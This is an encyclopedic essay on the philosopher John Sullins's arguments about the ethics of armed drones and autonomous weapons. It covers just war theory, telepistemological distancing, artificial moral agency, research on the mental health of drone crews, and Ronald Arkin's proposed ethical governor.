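# John P. Sullins on the ethics of robotic and telerobotic warfare

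## Who John Sullins is and the terms his argument uses

John P. Sullins is a philosopher of technology at Sonoma State University in California. Between 2009 and 2014 he published several papers on armed drones, weapons that might choose their own targets, and machines that deceive an enemy. He judges all these technologies by just war theory, the body of moral thought on when people may start a war and how they may fight it. He thinks robots could in principle help armies fight more justly, but in 2010 he also thought the armed forces should stop killing with drones and return them to reconnaissance.

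### Career and writings on war

Sullins trained in the field he criticises. His first degree was in aeronautical operations. He then took a master's in philosophy, with a thesis on artificial life, the attempt to reproduce the functions of living things in software or chemistry. In 2002 he finished a doctorate in philosophy, computers and cognitive science at Binghamton University. His Sonoma State University faculty page, *John P. Sullins III*, lists his dissertation as a computational study of ethics and morality.

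In *Aspects of Telerobotic Systems*, a 2010 interview with the editor Gerhard Dabringer, Sullins explained how he came to work on the ethics of military robots. When he was a student, the roboticist Rodney Brooks persuaded him that AI would make progress on its big questions only by putting machines into the real world. He therefore studied autonomous robots and evolutionary systems, and soon began to worry about their military uses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came just before he finished his doctorate, and a great deal of money for military robotics followed. Several of his peers went into defence contract research, but Sullins chose academic philosophy because it seemed the best place from which to speak about the ethics of robots. He has taught at Sonoma State since 2003, according to PhilPeople's *John P. Sullins*.

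His writings on war begin with "Telerobotic Weapons Systems and the Ethical Conduct of War", a 2009 article in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers. One of his lasting worries is what he calls telepistemological distancing, the way that seeing the world through a robot changes what the operator believes about the world. In 2010 he published "RoboWarfare", on whether robots can behave more ethically than human soldiers, and gave the Dabringer interview. A 2013 book chapter, "Roboethics and Telerobotic Weapons Systems", is on the narrower question of whether anyone can control such weapons intelligently, and he doubted that militaries at the time fully did. He also published a conference paper on arms control that year and a chapter on deception in robotic and cyber warfare in 2014.

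Sullins has kept working on the subject. In *John Sullins awarded funding from the Department of Defense* (2024), Sonoma State University announced a two-year award of $499,527 for a tool to assess the ethical risks of military AI. Sullins (2025) discussed that project in a talk, *Project STORM, Sociotechnical Operations Risk Management*, along with the new problems that language models pose for military uses.

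### Telerobots, semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, first published in 2006 and later revised, Sullins sorts robots into two groups. Telerobots are machines that a person controls remotely and that make only minimal decisions themselves. By this definition, NASA's Mars rovers and the Predator, the American armed drone, are telerobots. Autonomous robots make at least some of the major decisions about their actions through their own programming. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that works out its own route across the floor counts as autonomous.

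The Predator did not fit neatly into one category. In KPBS's *Pros and Cons of Robotic Warfare*, a 2009 radio discussion, Sullins called it semi-autonomous because it flew itself to its mission and people stepped in when things became more dangerous. Barbara Fletcher, a US Navy engineer on the same programme, described a telerobot as a machine whose human operator at least supervises it over a direct link and can order it to turn left, drop the bomb or come home. By her description, the Predator was also a telerobot. The two labels are compatible, and under either one a person decides whether to fire. "Telerobot" means that the operator is somewhere else, and "semi-autonomous" means that the machine does part of the work alone.

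An autonomous weapon removes that decision. *The Morality of Robotic War* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same distinction. A person pilots a drone and decides to fire, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets once someone has activated it. Engineers often use "autonomous" more loosely. Fletcher worked on autonomous underwater robots that nobody would call autonomous weapons. They surveyed the seabed and came back, and people then searched the data for mines. The robots had to be autonomous because the communications links available in the air do not exist underwater.

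Sullins argues that responsibility for a robot's actions depends on whether it is a telerobot or an autonomous robot. Humans make all the major decisions for a telerobot, so its designers, programmers and users are responsible for what it does. The programmers of an autonomous robot are only partly responsible, much as parents are only part of the cause of a grown child's choices.

Sullins expected humans to gradually lose the decision to fire. If commanders find that waiting for someone to authorise a shot puts their machines at a disadvantage in fast combat, he argued, they will want machines that do not wait. Fletcher was more sceptical. When she entered the business some 25 years earlier, people told her that full autonomy was ten years away, and by 2009 nobody would promise even that. Sullins pointed to the money going into robotic weapons. The US Army had gone from perhaps a hundred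 of them at the start of its wars to thousands, and he cited a mandate to make a third of its ground fighting vehicles unmanned by 2015, a target the Army came nowhere near meeting. His own forecast of "significantly semi-autonomous vehicles within ten years" was cautious, since he already called the Predator semi-autonomous. On full autonomy, he still looks closer to right than Fletcher, since CNAS wrote in 2015 that some autonomous weapons were already technically possible.

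### Just war theory and the return to peace

Philosophers usually divide just war theory into two parts. The first covers the decision to go to war: a state needs a just cause, such as defence against attack, and must have run out of peaceful options. The second covers conduct during the war. Soldiers may attack combatants but may not target civilians, and the harm they expect to do to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. An army can meet the requirements of one part and fail those of the other, for example by committing atrocities in a war it had just cause to fight. Rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and how its forces may use violence in a given mission, belong to the second part.

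Robots raise questions about both conduct in war and the decision to go to war. A drone crew mistaking a farmer for a bomber is a problem of conduct. Robots also bear on the decision to go to war because they put fewer of their owners' people at risk. Sparrow (2010), in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, suspected that governments saw unmanned systems as a way to fight abroad for long periods without losing support at home. *Predators or plowshares*, on Sparrow's website, similarly warns that robotic weapons may make war politically easier by promoting the illusion of a war without casualties.

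Sullins relies most on the part of the theory about how wars end. He told the KPBS audience that a war must move quickly to a lasting peace, and that what people do in a war is just only if it leads to such a peace. In the Dabringer interview he applied this to weapons, saying that an army uses a telerobotic weapon ethically if, and only if, the weapon contributes to a quick return to peaceful relations.

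Sullins's version of just war theory is much stricter than the usual one. Most just war theorists treat the aim of peace as part of the decision to go to war, and then judge a particular strike by whom it hits and how much harm it does. For Sullins, an accurate strike on a lawful target can still be wrong if it leaves the people around it unwilling ever to make peace. His reason is that enemies are moral agents too, and that a war ought to end with both sides able to respect one another again. He cites the European enemies of the Second World War, who are now close allies, as evidence that this is possible.

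The example supports his argument less than he thinks. Allied bombers killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians, and the alliance still formed afterwards, which suggests that how a war is settled can matter more than how it is fought. Also, nobody in a control room can know whether a strike will shorten the war or help cause the next one, and it may take a decade to find out. So the requirement seems more usable as a standard for a campaign, or for a policy of drone strikes, than for a single strike.

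Sullins admits that just war theory is controversial and flawed, but says he uses it because no rival theory works better. He would rather that states settled their differences by diplomacy. On the radio he went further and granted that war is probably not ethical in the first place. When a caller named Alan dismissed just war theory as obsolete and asked for alternatives to war, Sullins mostly agreed, and added that robots might weaken the incentive to look for peaceful solutions by reducing the burden of fighting for one side.

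This is a thin defence of the theory, because Sullins asserts that its rivals do worse but does not examine them. There are still reasons to use it. Armed forces already profess to follow most of its rules, so a general cannot easily dismiss an argument based on them. A pacifist, who condemns both drones and rifles, can say little about which is worse. Sullins thinks that to be just, an act of war must at least take place during a war, and he finds no moral justification for CIA strikes that kill civilians in countries that are not at war with the United States.

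### What counts as an artificial moral agent

Sullins wants a moral agent in full control of every part of a decision to shoot. He would accept an artificial moral agent instead of a human if anyone could build one. He told Dabringer that such a machine must have autonomy, intentionality and responsibility, though he uses all three terms in a modest sense.

*Autonomy* means that the system makes decisions for itself. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins uses the word in its engineering sense, meaning that no other agent directly controls the machine. A telerobot is not autonomous in this sense because a person operates it remotely.

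*Intentionality* means that the system intends to change the situation it is in. Sullins says a machine meets this condition if its behavior is so complex and seemingly deliberate that observers have to explain it by a disposition to do good or harm. He does not ask for proof of an inner mental state, which he thinks nobody could supply for humans either.

*Responsibility* is the least clear of these terms because he defines it in two ways. In the interview, he requires that some moral responsibility be delegated to the system. In the paper, he requires the machine to behave in a way that makes sense only if we assume it has a duty to somebody, as a robot nurse might behave as if it believed it had to care for its patient. These requirements differ because a defence ministry could formally delegate responsibility to almost any machine without changing how it behaves. The paper's version is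 the better guide to his view, since he also says that machines able to make shooting decisions intelligently are a long way off.

Sullins deliberately leaves personhood and free will off the list. The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord had argued that robots can never be moral agents because they can do only what their programs determine. His laboratory's robot PERI is programmed either to hold a globe, which represents a good act, or to drop it, which represents a bad one. If the program includes a random element, PERI may surprise its programmers, but it still hasn't chosen what to do. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program people too, so if Bringsjord's argument works, humans are not moral agents either. He concludes that free will is a red herring. This reply works against the argument as Bringsjord put it, but a critic could instead require the ability to look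 back on one's upbringing and reject parts of it, which people can do and PERI cannot.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin objected on more practical grounds that calling robots moral agents needlessly complicates the question of whom to blame. Sullins replies by comparing machines that lack full moral agency to guard dogs. The most important moral decision is whether to own and use one, and most of the blame for what it does falls on the owner and operator. Sullins thought no weapon of the time came close to full agency, so he and Arkin would both have blamed humans in every actual case.

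He may have become more skeptical of machines since then. In the paper, "merely apparent" beliefs are enough for moral agency. But *As Pentagon accepts AI, experts are cautious*, a report in the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress on a talk he gave in February 2026, quotes him complaining that machines "act as if they care, but they don't really".

### The two camps in the debate

Sullins (2013), in *An ethical analysis of the case for robotic weapons arms control*, a paper he gave in Tallinn, divides writers on these weapons into two camps. One includes the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who think the weapons have multiple moral failings and that states must severely limit them or perhaps give them up. The three helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to press for treaty talks, according to E-International Relations'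 *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*. Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, wanted robot ethics to find rules that keep real robots from harming people, and turned to military robots because they drew by far the most funding.

The other camp holds that telerobotic and semi-autonomous weapons can, at least in some cases, make combat marginally more just. Sullins places Arkin in this camp, along with the philosophers Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and Bradley Strawser, the roboticist George Bekey, and a "Brooks" whose first name he does not give. Arkin, who has designed an "ethical governor" to block a weapon's unlawful attacks, asks whether it is so hard to believe that robots could treat people more humanely in battle than people treat each other. Brooks is probably Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Defense Department official, not Rodney Brooks, who inspired Sullins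 as a student. MERIP's *Liberal Sophistry About Drones* (2012) quotes her arguing that drones kill far fewer civilians than other ways of waging war.

The division is a bit too neat, because the two sides are often talking about different machines. Rosa Brooks defends drones that a human controls, while Arkin's most ambitious claims are about robots that would act on their own. Someone could consistently agree with Brooks about the Predator and with Sparrow about autonomous weapons.

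Sullins's position is hard to classify. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) cites him alongside Arkin as someone who would permit killer robots so long as they lead to fewer deaths than human soldiers do. That fits poorly with his advice to take armed drones off lethal missions. Sullins's own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Information Technology and Moral Values*, describes his position better. He lists his work among that of ethicists who cautiously accept automated warfare, provided that it improves conduct in war, and he lists Asaro and Sharkey among the highly sceptical.

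In the Tallinn paper, Sullins is concerned about reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals and standards to suit the technology they have. An army that owns drones may gradually come to read just war theory in whatever way permits their use. Sullins therefore recommends caution with these weapons until someone has analysed how far reverse adaptation has gone.

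## Remote-controlled weapons and the judgement of their operators

Sullins's case against armed drones starts from a general premise about technology. In his chapter on telerobotic weapons in Michelfelder, McCarthy and Goldberg's *Philosophy and Engineering* (2013), he writes that people use a technology ethically when they control it intelligently to further a moral good. Both conditions are necessary, so a strike in a just cause is still unethical if the people running the drone do not control it intelligently. Sullins assumes for the sake of argument that some wars are just, and asks only about control.

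Sullins takes his account of intelligent control from Carl Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, who sets three requirements. People must know what end the technology ought to serve, know the consequences of using it before they use it, and act on both kinds of knowledge. Sullins doubted that militaries were fully meeting these requirements.

The second requirement makes more sense as a matter of degree, since no artillery officer knows exactly what a shell will do and a literal reading would rule out nearly every weapon. We then need to know whether a drone crew is worse at foreseeing the results of its missile than a bomber pilot or a platoon calling in mortar fire. Sullins rarely makes that comparison, and mostly compares the drone with a pair of binoculars.

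### What an operator can know through a drone

A soldier with binoculars has good reason to trust what she sees. Light passes through the lenses according to laws of optics that she could learn and check for herself, so a reliable chain of causes connects a man on a hill to her belief that he is there. A drone's chain is longer, and its operator cannot check most of it. Sensors search for particular things, and software processes and enhances the images before they reach the screen. Sullins points out that roboticists struggle to make a robot recognise a soda can in a laboratory. On a battlefield, the enemy is also trying to fool the operator, and neutral people are walking about in the same scene.

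The question of when an operator really knows something is at the core of what Sullins calls telepistemological distancing. To answer it, he borrows D. M. Armstrong's theory of knowledge. Sullins treats the crew and the drone as a single agent and considers the proposition that there is an enemy in a certain house and no civilians. The agent knows this only if, within a small margin of error, it believes the proposition when it is true and would not believe it if it were false. A lucky guess or a gut feeling doesn't count. The absence of civilians is much harder to establish than the presence of an enemy, because a crew can watch an armed man walk through the door, but hours of video won't show who was already inside when the drone arrived.

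Sullins uses the term "epistemic noise" for anything that distorts the operator's beliefs. It can come from the equipment, which may filter out or alter what the operator needs to see, or from the operator, who brings social, political and ethical assumptions to the image. Sullins admits that binoculars don't remove these assumptions either, but he thought the problem was worse with drones because of who was flying them. In the Dabringer interview, he complained that soldiers of the "X-Box generation" arrived already desensitised to violence, and that enlisted soldiers and CIA personnel were flying drones although only officers received any training in just war theory.

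His evidence for all this is thin. He offers none for the effect of video games. For the equipment, he relies on a passage in P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* about the crowded airspace over Baghdad, where a small Raven drone flew into a manned helicopter. The collision suggests that drone pilots can lose track of the aircraft around them, but it is little evidence of whether they can distinguish fighters from civilians.

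On KPBS in 2009, Sullins gave the example of a drone crew that sees a person running away from a roadside. The person may be running because he has just planted a bomb, or because he has just seen somebody else plant one. Sullins said the two would look the same on the video.

Suppose, for illustration, that one bomber runs for every four frightened witnesses. The chance that any given runner is a bomber is then 20%. If bombers and witnesses run in the same way, the chance is still 20% after the crew has watched him run. The footage has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change anyone's belief. An operator who still becomes convinced that he has seen a bomber is affected by both sources of noise. The picture leaves out the information that would distinguish a bomber from a witness, and the operator fills the gap with his own assumptions.

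But binoculars wouldn't settle the question either, since a soldier on a nearby roof would see the same man running. She could shout at him to stop, which the crew can't do, but she might also shoot him out of fear. The crew is in no danger, so it can wait unless friendly troops are about to drive down the road. It can also review earlier footage, which may show who dug the hole if the drone has been circling for hours. The example shows that an image can be dangerously ambiguous, but Sullins has no figures to show that distance makes judgement worse on balance.

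### Shift work and the normalization of warfare

Sullins also objects to where the operators live. One of the US Air Force's main drone bases is just outside Las Vegas. By his account, pilots drove to work, flew combat missions for three hours and went home to their families. On the radio, he imagined them going to the pool or seeing a film before coming back to fight again.

Sullins's main objection to fighting by remote control, even if every operator gets home safely, is that war ought to be an exception. If fighting becomes an ordinary job, people may lose interest in ending it. He also thinks that switching between killing and family life may damage the operators. Finally, he warns that if a country fights only enemies who cannot strike back in kind, its citizens might hardly notice that it is at war.

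Sullins expected the job of flying drones to pass to cheaper workers as the aircraft became easier to fly, first to enlisted soldiers and then perhaps to private contractors. He was happy for civilians to fly drones that search for earthquake survivors or watch for fires, but he told Dabringer that the world did not need "a stealthy telerobotic mercenary air force".

The worry about operators is separate from the worry about the public, and it is weaker than it looks. Bomber crews in the Second World War spent evenings in English pubs between raids, and few of them can have found the war ordinary, though unlike drone crews they had a good chance of dying in it. The worry about the public is plausible, because casualties among a country's own troops are a large part of why its wars become unpopular. Moving the control rooms away from Las Vegas would not change that. Sullins doubted that anyone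 could reverse the trend, since it suited both commanders and crews.

### "Surgical" strikes, hatred and the CIA

Distance also changes how the two sides see each other. The operator sees a warm shape on a thermal image, and the people below see only a machine. Sullins calls this an "antiseptic layer" between the combatants and thinks it helps each side forget that the other side are moral agents. The public's view is distorted too, because drones film their own attacks and the armed forces can choose which films to release. Viewers mostly see the successes, conclude that war has become surgical, and become more willing to support another war.

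The people attacked with these weapons see them very differently. They have called the weapons cowardly and said that they kill large numbers of civilians. Sullins says that whether or not these accusations are true, the image alone will hinder peace and cause hatred to pass from one generation to the next.

That makes his charge depend on what people in the target areas think, and their opinions are mixed. His own arms control paper, in Podins, Stinissen and Maybaum's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2013), cites reporting that many residents of Pakistan's tribal areas grudgingly preferred drone strikes to army operations or less selective bombing. A strike destroyed a few houses, while a ground offensive could turn a whole village into refugees. This weakens the claim that drones are especially likely to produce hatred but doesn't refute it, because people can prefer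 drone strikes to the alternatives and still not forgive those who carry them out.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that drone strikes are "surgical". President Obama's administration said that the strikes were tightly controlled and killed few civilians, but officials often counted every adult man in the blast area as a combatant, which would keep the reported civilian toll low even if the strikes were careless.

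Sullins is most critical of CIA strikes outside war zones. He traces the practice to 2002, when a Predator killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, a terrorist suspect, in Yemen. Americans widely applauded the strike, but allied countries were uneasy. Drones then became the preferred way to kill suspects hiding in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, because no American agent was at risk and the aircraft could wait unseen for hours. Sullins sees the practical appeal but finds no moral justification. He objects that the CIA is not a military body and that its strikes in countries not at war with the United States could turn the whole planet into a potential battlefield.

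This verdict combines objections to who is firing and where. Sullins wanted trained military personnel to fly such missions to create a clear chain of responsibility, which would answer the first objection but not the second. He also wanted the missions to respect the self-determination of the countries they flew over, hit only confirmed military targets, and harm no civilians even as a side effect. The last demand goes beyond ordinary just war theory, and few air campaigns of any kind could satisfy it.

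Pakistan complicates the objection about place. The Tallinn paper notes that its government arguably benefited from the strikes, which killed its enemies while it publicly criticised the Americans. If a government privately consents, it is harder to say that the strikes violate its country's self-determination, although the civilians living under them did not consent.

### Reverse adaptation and arms control

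By 2013 Sullins had a deeper worry, that reverse adaptation might change the standards people use to judge drones. He took the term from the political theorist Langdon Winner, and his main example was mass production. Factories did not fit the way people lived, so people changed their lives to fit the factories, and the upheaval contributed to two centuries of conflict.

He thinks the process has already blurred the idea of a war zone in the case of drones. Because drones habitually fired far from any recognised battlefield, people began to argue about what counted as one, even though a drone's physical position should make it easy to say whether it is inside an area of conflict. Civilians in the places drones attacked could no longer tell whether they were in the line of fire. The technology also changes faster than the laws governing it, and by the time lawmakers notice the gap, the new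 practice may seem so normal that nobody sees it as a gap.

Sullins draws two cautions from this for anyone writing an arms control treaty. Existing law will not be enough, so new rules will have to be written as the technology develops. And because the technology will always be ahead of the rules, designers must build in just war principles from the start. He disagrees here with Sharkey, who thinks roboticists should avoid working on drones. Sullins would rather have people with Sharkey's scruples on the design teams. He wants treaty talks to begin but does not think a complete ban is realistic, except for robots carrying weapons of mass destruction and for uses that break the ethical limits he proposes.

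Sullins warns that technology is distorting just war theory, and then concludes that the theory's norms need to be "redefined and renegotiated". Both may be true, but he then needs a way to tell legitimate revisions from reverse adaptation, and he doesn't give one. One rough test is whether a state would accept its new reading of the rules if a rival were flying drones over its territory. The broad American idea of a battlefield would probably have failed this test.

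### His conditions for using armed drones

Sullins did not expect anyone to take his advice and return drones to reconnaissance. "I do know that that will never happen", he told Dabringer. As a fallback he wanted them to fire only under tight scrutiny and in declared combat zones, and he listed five conditions for reducing the harm that distancing does. One is that a moral agent must control every part of the decision to fire. The other four are:

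- *Sensors.* The display must show the information that an ethical decision needs as well as the target, and human beings must be easy to recognise as human. If engineers can't achieve this, nobody should use the machine as a weapon.
- *Training.* Operators must have full training in just war theory. Since only officers received it at the time, only officers should control armed telerobots.
- *Normalization.* Armed forces should avoid shift-work fighting. They must also keep control centres away from civilian neighbourhoods, because a control centre is a legitimate military target.
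- *Lasting peace.* Nobody may use the weapons in a way that prolongs or deepens the hatred that the war has caused.

The condition on sensors is the most useful, because engineers could test a display against it before anyone fires a missile. The last condition is much harder to apply, for the reasons given earlier. Returning drones to reconnaissance would also solve less than Sullins suggests, because a drone's pictures still contain epistemic noise when a jet or an artillery battery fires based on them. The main gain is that another person gets a chance to question the pictures.

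Training may not be enough either. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that moral skill comes from repeated practice, so a soldier who has only read about just war theory won't have it. She fears that automation will take away this practice, which she calls moral deskilling. A person who no longer makes decisions about force will be poorly prepared to overrule a machine that does. Today's drone crews still make those decisions, so her argument applies more strongly to people who may one day supervise dozens of drones at once. She doubts that simulators can replace the lost practice, and would rather use AI to show soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield.

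### The case for a duty to use drones

Sullins accepts the obvious reply to his argument, that drones keep soldiers alive. He liked a call to KPBS from a man named Chuck, who had worked with reconnaissance drones in Vietnam, where light observation helicopters did the same job. Chuck recalled that about half of the helicopter pilots were killed. Sullins told Dabringer that replacing a soldier at risk with a machine is "a moral good", though not an unequivocal one, since the machine is still aimed at people. In the chapter, he stresses that he is not arguing for sending soldiers into danger when a telerobot could do the work.

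In a passage that the Tallinn paper quotes, Bradley Strawser argues that any technology that better protects a soldier fighting justly is at least a prima facie ethical improvement, and that armies have a duty to use it unless they have strong reasons not to. In his view, states ought to switch to remote aircraft wherever they can if doing so does not significantly reduce the operators' ability to fight within the rules of just conduct. His argument rests on the idea that it is wrong to make someone run a deadly risk for no benefit.

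Sullins stresses that the argument covers only uninhabited aircraft and applies only to a just war. Strawser doubts that all recent drone campaigns have met the second condition. The example of Chuck's helicopters is also weaker than it seems, because it supports the use of reconnaissance drones, which Sullins accepts.

Sullins and Strawser differ mainly over what to do while nobody knows whether telepistemological distancing makes operators misjudge whom they are killing. If it does, it reduces their ability to fight justly, and Strawser's duty to use drones no longer applies, because it depends on that ability being preserved. If it doesn't, Sullins loses much of his case about control, although his worries about the public and about lasting peace would remain. In the meantime, Strawser would use the drones unless there is good evidence against them. Sullins said that without the data nobody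 can use these weapons rationally, and therefore nobody can use them ethically. Strawser's default seems more reasonable for a war that is already under way, because the danger to the soldiers is certain and the distortion is only suspected. It is much less persuasive for strikes that would never happen if they required a pilot on board.

### What studies of drone crews have found

In 2010 Sullins asked the armed forces to investigate whether telepistemological distancing is real and whether drone pilots see the war as "a kind of super realistic video game". Research since then has mostly been about the operators' mental health.

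The results of the US military's first attempt to measure the strain on drone pilots came out in 2011. According to WRVO (2011), 29% of the participating pilots said they were burned out and highly fatigued. The Air Force did not consider this level of stress dangerous.

Surveys have found lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) symptoms among drone operators than among troops returning from deployment. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues studied 1,084 Air Force drone operators in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014). According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014), 4.3% reported a pattern of moderate to extreme PTSD symptoms, compared with 10% to 18% of returning troops. The operators' medical records showed a rate of only 1%, which suggests that many of those with symptoms had no diagnosis. Another Air Force survey, *Symptoms of Psychological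 Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2014), also found lower rates than among soldiers back from Iraq and Afghanistan.

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues later surveyed the crews in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) and found that 6.15% of participants met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher among those who worked 51 hours or more, and rose with the number of events in which bystanders had died.

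The newest review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion, though its account of PTSD is inconsistent. It reports that crews who carry out strikes suffer more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. The reviewers, who work at Chinese military hospitals, state that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops. Yet the main figure they cite, 8.2% of US Army operators within two years, is below the range they give for deployed combat troops. Part of the confusion is over definitions, because a PTSD diagnosis usually requires exposure to a threat of death or serious injury, and drone operators are not in danger themselves. Xue and colleagues think that moral injury, the distress of having violated one's own ethical beliefs,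 better describes what operators suffer.

These results support Sullins's claim that watching destruction on a screen can be traumatic, at least for a minority. They count against the idea that operators think they are playing a video game, since they would then be unlikely to suffer more when bystanders died. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of Israeli operators, likewise describes them as physically far from combat but psychologically on the battlefield. The 12-hour shifts that Xue and colleagues call typical also sound little like the relaxed three-hour job that Sullins described.

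None of this tests telepistemological distancing itself, because a pilot can be distressed by a strike and still have misidentified the man he killed. To test it, researchers would have to show crews footage of people whose identities were already known and compare their mistakes with those of soldiers on the ground. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to direct the Secretary of Defense to do more research on PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety among drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them.

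## Whether robots can fight more ethically than soldiers

Like Sullins, Arkin worries about killing at a distance. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that bombing Afghanistan from Nevada allows "numbed killing", in which people lose awareness that the end product is dead human beings. But Sullins wants to take armed drones off lethal missions, while Arkin wants to build restraint into the weapon. He thinks autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

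### Arkin's reasons

Arkin claims that robots can fight more ethically than people, and that this would save civilian lives, but he doesn't expect robots to be perfectly ethical.

Arkin's most persuasive reason for thinking robots could fight more ethically than soldiers is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a man is armed may shoot because waiting could get her killed. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. It also feels no fear or anger, which Arkin blames for many wartime crimes. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than any human. And a robot working alongside soldiers could report abuses it observed, which might deter some of them.

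Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress notice only the information that fits what they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, apparently in part for this reason. But machines make strange mistakes too. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, mentions an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle.

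The argument about self-preservation supports remote control as much as autonomy. Barbara Fletcher, the Navy engineer, made this point in the KPBS discussion. People who operate a robot from a safe place aren't afraid for their lives, so they can pick out a specific target and follow the rules of engagement. Autonomy mainly adds speed and removes whatever emotions the operator still has.

Removing emotions may not be a clear gain. On the same programme, Sullins repeated the roboticists' argument that machines without fear or anger would be less likely to commit a massacre like My Lai, but said he wasn't sure this was true. A caller named Kevin, a former Marine who had served in Vietnam, said that battle-hardened troops often hold back from killing a woman or child, and that a drone lacks this restraint. Arkin himself cites a study of American troops in the Second World War in which only 15%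 had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure, but if it is roughly right, emotions prevent a great deal of killing as well as causing some.

### What troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin and Sullins both rely on MHAT IV, the US Army's fourth mental health survey of its forces in Iraq. Survey teams in Iraq collected questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines from August to October 2006. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the survey was the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics.

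About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property without need. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. The answers about attitudes, as Arkin and the Associated Press report them, were worse:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
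| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Arkin's list implies that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% for the same survey. It also reports that 13% of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of about 10% for all mistreatment. A second survey of 2,195 soldiers in 2007 gave results similar to those in the paper, so the overall pattern is probably right.

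In the Dabringer interview, Sullins took the survey to suggest that even highly trained troops are pragmatic about bending their rules of engagement. That is true of a minority, but most troops did not report that their unit modified the rules. Someone who says in a survey that torture is sometimes acceptable may also never torture anyone. The figures on conduct are better evidence, but they depend on people admitting to misconduct, and the choice of units probably makes them too high for the force as a whole.

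The survey also didn't measure how often troops unlawfully killed people, which is what Arkin's proposed check on a robot's weapons would prevent. The personal misconduct it measured was insults, blows and damage to property. It has no figures for robots either, so it can show that soldiers could behave better, but not that robots would behave better than they do.

Arkin thinks it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, even with training. Warner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders gave their troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed said they had damaged property unnecessarily, and afterwards 5.0% did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.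 The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who have just had the training know which answers their commanders want, but such training is also much cheaper than a robot.

The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. But Warner and colleagues found that intense combat was the best predictor of misconduct, and that PTSD no longer predicted it once they accounted for how much combat a soldier had seen. This complicates the idea that disturbed soldiers are the problem. It fits Arkin's view that battle itself wears down restraint, though again an operator in a distant control room would avoid much of the combat.

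### How the ethical governor works

Arkin named his ethical governor after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a safe speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It works as follows:

1. The robot's controller proposes to attack something. The perception software has already classified the target, for example as a combatant, and its certainty must be above a threshold for the mission.
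2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with its prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
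4. It then looks for an obligation to attack. Unless at least one rule requires lethal force, the robot doesn't fire.
5. Finally, it searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of collateral damage. The acceptable amount depends on the military importance of the target, on a scale from one to five.

If the governor blocks an attack, it records which rule was responsible, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

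Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy, and one rule required engaging enemy convoys. The governor selected a bomb, the drone's most effective weapon. It rejected release points that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and selected one that would spare both. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi, but that was within the limit for this target.

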